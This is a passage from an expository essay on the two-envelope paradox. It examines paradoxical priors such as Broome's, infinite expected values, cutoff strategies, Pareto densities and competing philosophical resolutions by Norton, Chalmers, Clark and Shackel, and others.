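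In Broome's example, the smaller amount M is 2^n dollars with probability 2^n/3^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. So M is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9 and $4 with probability 4/27. Each probability is two thirds of the one before, and they add up to one. Ackermans describes a procedure that could make such a prior reasonable. Someone starts with $1 and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in three, doubling the money for every tail until the first head. M then has Broome's probabilities, and a player who knows the procedure has no reason to hold any other prior.

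A player who finds $1 is certain to gain by switching. At any larger amount x, p(x) is two thirds of p(x/2), which is more than the half that switching requires. Her chance of holding the smaller amount is 2/5, and the other envelope is worth

2/5 × 2x + 3/5 × x/2 = 1.1x.

(Gill prints 3/5 for the chance of doubling, but his expected value for the other envelope, also 1.1x, is correct only if that chance is 2/5.) The expected gain is now 10 percent instead of 25, but the player again knows before she looks that she will want to switch. This time her prior is proper and her posterior probabilities are correct.

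Nalebuff published a paradoxical prior in 1989, three years before Christensen and Utts's paper. Each power of two in it is about 0.71 times as probable as the one before. Nalebuff calculated that the player would have a 1/3 chance of holding the smaller amount and would be indifferent, but under his prior the chance is actually 41 percent and the other envelope is worth about 1.12x. Norton also reports that he could not reproduce some of Nalebuff's figures. Ackermans cites the 1996 exchange between Blachman and Christensen and Utts for a further example.

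A player is indifferent to switching when the chance that the other envelope holds more is 1/3. This happens when the prior probabilities halve each time the amount doubles, as they do in the St. Petersburg game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that is the first toss, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If one envelope holds a St. Petersburg prize and the other holds twice as much, a player who finds any amount x above $2 can expect exactly x from the unopened envelope. If the probabilities fall by less than half at each doubling, switching has the higher expected value. Norton considers all priors in which each probability is k times the one before, with k between 1/2 and 1. Broome's prior has k = 2/3.

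### Why the expected value is infinite

Every paradoxical prior gives M an infinite expected value. Suppose M equals some amount m with positive probability w. If the player finds 2m, switching gains money on average only if p(2m) is more than w/2. For the same reason, p(4m) must be more than w/4, p(8m) more than w/8, and so on. The amount m contributes m × w to the expected value of M. The amount 2m contributes more than 2m × w/2, which equals m × w, and each further doubling also contributes more than m × w. The expected value is therefore infinite, because it includes infinitely many contributions of at least m × w.

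With a density, switching pays at x if g(x) is more than a quarter of g(x/2). If this holds for every x, amounts between $2 and $4 contribute more to the expected value than those between $1 and $2, because they are twice as big, cover an interval twice as wide, and have a density more than a quarter as high (2 × 2 × ¼ = 1). Each further doubling of the range contributes more than the one before, so the expected value is again infinite.

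Gill gives a shorter argument that does not depend on doubling. If the other envelope's expected value is more than x for every amount x the player might see, averaging over x makes its overall expected value larger than that of the player's own envelope. But by symmetry the two overall expected values are equal, so they cannot be finite.

A prior with an infinite expected value does not always favour switching. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (2000), the philosophers Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel describe such a prior, whose probabilities eventually fall by slightly more than half each time the amount doubles. A player with that prior should switch at $1 and $2 and keep anything larger.

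### A cutoff can always be higher

A cutoff adds M/2 to the player's winnings when it falls between the two sums. If the sums are powers of two, a cutoff of 2^N does this only when M is 2^N, so its average gain is half of 2^N × p(2^N). That is half of one term in the sum for the expected value of M. When the expected value is finite, these terms shrink toward zero, and a very high cutoff is worth almost nothing. With Broome's prior the gain is

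½ × 2^N × 2^N/3^(N+1) = (4/3)^N/6,

which grows without limit. A cutoff of $1 gains about 17 cents a game, one of $1,024 gains $2.96, and one of about a billion dollars (2^30) gains $933. All the while, M is only $1 or $2 in five games out of nine.

Every cutoff is therefore worse than the next one up, so no cutoff is best. Raising the cutoff without limit leads to switching at every amount, but this is no better than never switching, because it only replaces one randomly chosen envelope with the other.

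This is awkward for the Bayesian rule of taking the option with the higher expected value at every x. A player who follows the rule always switches, so she has the same chance of ending with each sum as a player who never looks. A player who switches only at $1,024 or less has a better policy. Their chances differ only when M is $1,024, in which case the second player always ends with $2,048 and the first does so half the time. Yet at every amount above $1,024, the first player's choice looked better.

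### Pareto densities and the missing factor

The continuous version of Broome's example uses a Pareto density, a common model for quantities such as wealth that are occasionally enormous. Let M be at least $1, with g(m) proportional to m^(−a−1) for some positive number a. The smaller a is, the more slowly the density falls. A player who finds less than $2 must hold the smaller amount. For any larger x, the correct density rule gives her a chance of

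1/(1 + 2^a)

of holding the smaller amount. Switching pays if this is above 1/3, which means that a is below 1. These are also the values of a, apart from the borderline case a = 1, for which M has an infinite expected value.

| a | Chance of holding the smaller amount | Value of the other envelope | Value by the uncorrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.12x | 0.89x |
| 1 | 33% | x | 0.80x |
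| 2 | 20% | 0.80x | 0.67x |

The case a = 0.5 is Chalmers's example in the 1994 draft of his *The Two-Envelope Paradox*. In this case, the player always switches if the missing factor of 1/2 is included, but without it she would keep every amount from $2 up.

The same holds for all Pareto densities with a below 1. The uncorrected rule requires g(x)/g(x/2) to be more than one half, but for a Pareto density this ratio is 2^(−a−1), which is below one half for every positive a. More generally, no proper density can meet the uncorrected condition everywhere, so under that rule a proper density appears always to prevent the paradox.

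Chalmers reports that the philosophers Castell and Batens published this false proof in 1994, arguing that only an improper distribution could produce the paradox. He traces their error to the formula without the factor. The economist F. Trenery Dolbear made a similar mistake about the coin-filled game in an argument that appeared in Nalebuff's column. He concluded that no density could make Baba want to trade at every amount, but he compared the densities at x/2 and 2x without allowing for the different widths of the intervals around them. If Ali's amount has a Pareto density with a = 0.25, Baba should always want to trade.

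Christensen and Utts's warning about improper priors does not cover these cases, since the priors are proper. Their formula for discrete amounts, which never needed correcting, also leads to Broome's result. Conditioning on x therefore does not always produce some amounts at which the player should keep her envelope.

### A sum without a value

Norton accepts both halves of the paradox, that a player who finds $16 should expect to gain by switching and that the game favors neither player. Under Broome's prior, that player expects to gain $1.60. If she announces her $16 before her opponent opens his envelope, he learns that he has $8 or $32 and should expect to lose $1.60 by trading.

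Norton thinks the mistake is to combine the favorable results at $1, $2, $4 and so on into an overall expected gain. This would be an infinite sum of gains and losses that does not converge, so it has no value. As with equal weights on all the powers of two, the total seems positive, negative or zero depending on how one groups the terms. The paradox comes from choosing one grouping and treating its result as the sum.

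Playing many times would not resolve the matter. If a player always switches, her average gain over the games in which she found $16 settles near $1.60. Her average also settles on a gain for $32 or any other amount. But her average over all games never settles. Norton proves that, however large a range around zero one chooses, the average is more likely than not to be outside it after enough games. A single enormous win or loss, each equally likely, eventually outweighs all the other results.

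Norton also constructs a game without envelopes in which the same thing happens. A player and a casino each get a score by the same random procedure, which gives n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The lower scorer pays the higher scorer twice the square of the lower score. If the casino has scored 1, the player cannot lose and wins $1 on average. If it has scored 2, she has a 1/3 chance of winning $8 and a 1/2 chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $1.67. Her average gain is positive for every other casino score too, though the game is symmetric.

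Norton's account supports the 1992 method for an opened envelope. It also explains why the method's recommendations for individual amounts cannot be added up into a policy for all amounts.

### When every case favors switching

Even without a sum, a player may reason that if she would want to switch whatever amount x she saw, she should want to switch before looking. In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002), Chalmers rejects this reasoning with an example. Each of two envelopes contains the prize from a separate St. Petersburg game, so each has an infinite expected value before the player looks. Whatever she finds in hers is finite, while the other still has an infinite expected value, so she would want to switch. But while both envelopes are sealed, she has the same information about each and no reason to prefer either.

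Dominance reasoning infers that an option is better overall if it is better given every value of some unknown. Chalmers concludes that this inference is not valid in general. He had earlier treated the paradox as just another oddity of infinity, but came to think that this dealt with the numbers and not with the decision. On his later diagnosis, switching cannot be favorable at every amount if the expected value of the envelopes is finite. If it is infinite, switching may be favorable at every amount, but this does not make it favorable before the player looks. He leaves open exactly when dominance reasoning is safe.

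His explanation that any finite prize is disappointing when the expected value is infinite fits his own example better than Broome's. In Broome's game, once one sees x, the expected value of the other envelope is also finite, at 1.1x. Comparing cutoffs gives a more direct reason to distrust dominance there, because always switching is a worse policy than stopping at $1,024.

Ackermans separates several ways of completing the argument, each of which needs a different step:

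- One can infer that the other envelope has the higher expected value overall. This is a plain mathematical error, because both values are infinite.
- One can average the expected gains at each x and switch if the result is positive. Ackermans objects that this average is what the player now expects her expected gain to be after she looks, which is not the same as the gain from switching.
- One can assume that the value of an option today must equal the value one expects it to have for one's future self, a principle Ackermans takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.
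- One can adopt a rule, formulated by Alan Hájek, against choosing an option if one is certain that a rational future self will wish one had chosen the other.
- One can apply the dominance rule that Chalmers rejects, which Ackermans calls Expectation Dominance.

Ackermans regards the paradox as evidence against the last four rules. A defender of one of them could instead blame the infinite expected values, and Ackermans explicitly allows this choice for the rule about future selves. None of the rules is needed to decide what to do with an opened envelope, so rejecting them does not affect the posterior calculation that Christensen and Utts recommended.

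### Is infinity to blame?

Clark and Shackel think that blaming the paradox on infinity is too easy. They construct a paradoxical prior in which M is $1 with probability 1/6, and the probability of each later amount 2^n is half of the previous one plus (1/4)^n. The probabilities are 1/6, 1/3, 11/48 and so on, and they add up to one. Each probability is more than half of the previous one, so switching is favorable at every amount. But the excess over half shrinks so quickly that the expected gains, weighted by the chance of seeing each x, add up to 7/12 of a dollar, a finite total even though the envelopes have infinite expected values. The gain from switching only up to a cutoff rises toward the same figure as the cutoff increases.

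Clark and Shackel also change the payments so that the player receives or pays only the difference between the envelopes. The paradox remains even though she never collects either envelope's contents. They therefore deny that the puzzle is a version of the St. Petersburg game, where the difficulty is that nobody will pay a huge price to play despite the infinite expected value.

Their solution is to calculate the average differently. The gains average −7/12 when grouped by the amount in the other envelope, and zero when grouped by the total in both. They argue that only grouping by the total is right, because it pairs each gain with an equally likely loss of the same size. They apply this even after the player opens an envelope, and hold that she should be indifferent to switching unless she finds $1.

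Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, object to both conclusions. They argue that in standard decision theory, switching sealed envelopes has no expected value here because the sum does not converge absolutely (it would be infinite if losses were counted as gains). The theory therefore ranks neither option above the other. They also argue that grouping the terms symmetrically adds nothing to the observation that the envelopes are symmetric, and would not persuade anyone who preferred another grouping. Once the player sees x, however, only two outcomes are left and the sum is finite. With Clark and Shackel's prior, a player who finds $4 has an 11/27 chance of doubling it by switching, so the other envelope is worth about $4.44 on average and she should switch.

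Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, reply that ordinary convergence is enough for an expected value. That makes no difference here, since the sum doesn't converge in the ordinary sense either. Their main reply is that averaging over cases is a standard technique, and that one has to know which cases to use when different choices give different answers. They compare the envelope game with a variant in which someone fills the player's envelope first, then puts half or double that amount in the other, with odds chosen to match the posterior odds in the original game. They hold that the player in the variant should switch and expect to gain 7/12 of a dollar. The right grouping of cases has to reflect how the envelopes were filled.

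But the variant gives every pair of contents the same probability as the original. For example, the chance of $2 in the player's envelope and $4 in the other is 1/6 in both games. No one could tell from a record of past results, however long, which procedure had produced it. Clark and Shackel accept that their answer depends on causes as well as probabilities, and compare it to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to a forecast of the player's choice. The comparison seems weak, because nothing in the envelopes depends on such a forecast.

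Meacham and Weisberg have the better argument about the opened envelope. Even Clark and Shackel grant that a player who looked only at the games in which she found $2 would probably gain on average by switching. If Clark and Shackel were still right to recommend indifference, the 1992 method would fail even at a single known amount. The method still works if Meacham and Weisberg are right, and the sealed envelopes are then a different problem.

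### Limits on money and on its value

No real person can put unlimited money in an envelope. If the amount has an upper limit, M has a finite expected value, which rules out a paradoxical prior. Another way to get a finite expected value is to replace dollars with utility, a measure of how much the money is worth to the player. Nalebuff argues that if both players want to trade whatever they find, their expected utility must be infinite, even if they dislike risk. He considers infinite expected utility as "monstrous" a hypothesis as Littlewood's pack of cards.

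The paradox can arise even if each extra dollar is worth less to the player than the last. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of the amount. Doubling her money then gains her as much utility as halving it would lose, so she switches only if she is more likely to hold the smaller amount. For this to be true at every x, each doubling would have to be more probable than the one before, which is impossible with a proper prior. The paradox therefore does not arise in the usual game. But suppose the possible amounts are $2, $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, and the two envelopes hold neighboring amounts. Her utility then doubles at each step, and Broome's probabilities produce the paradox again. A similar game can be built for any utility that grows without limit, so only a utility with an upper limit avoids the paradox in all such games.

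Gill calls the appeal to bounded utility "too cheap". Researchers in finance, climatology and geophysics often find that distributions with infinite expected values are good approximations, even if the real quantities have some limit. Such a limit makes every expected value finite, but it hardly changes the game if it is far enough out.

Suppose, for example, that M has Broome's probabilities but can't exceed 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion. Its expected value is then about $132,600, but M exceeds that only about once in 1,500 games. Gill concludes here, as he does for priors that come close to even chances, that a higher expected value is no guide to action. This is persuasive for the average over all games, but less so for a single known amount. If the player finds $16, the other envelope holds $8 or $32, and over a thousand such games the average amount in the other envelope would usually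 be within a dollar of $17.60.

With this limit, Christensen and Utts's resolution works as they intended, because the player should now keep her envelope if it contains about $2.2 trillion. She would find that amount about once in 66 million games. In every other game, she should still switch according to the Bayesian calculation.
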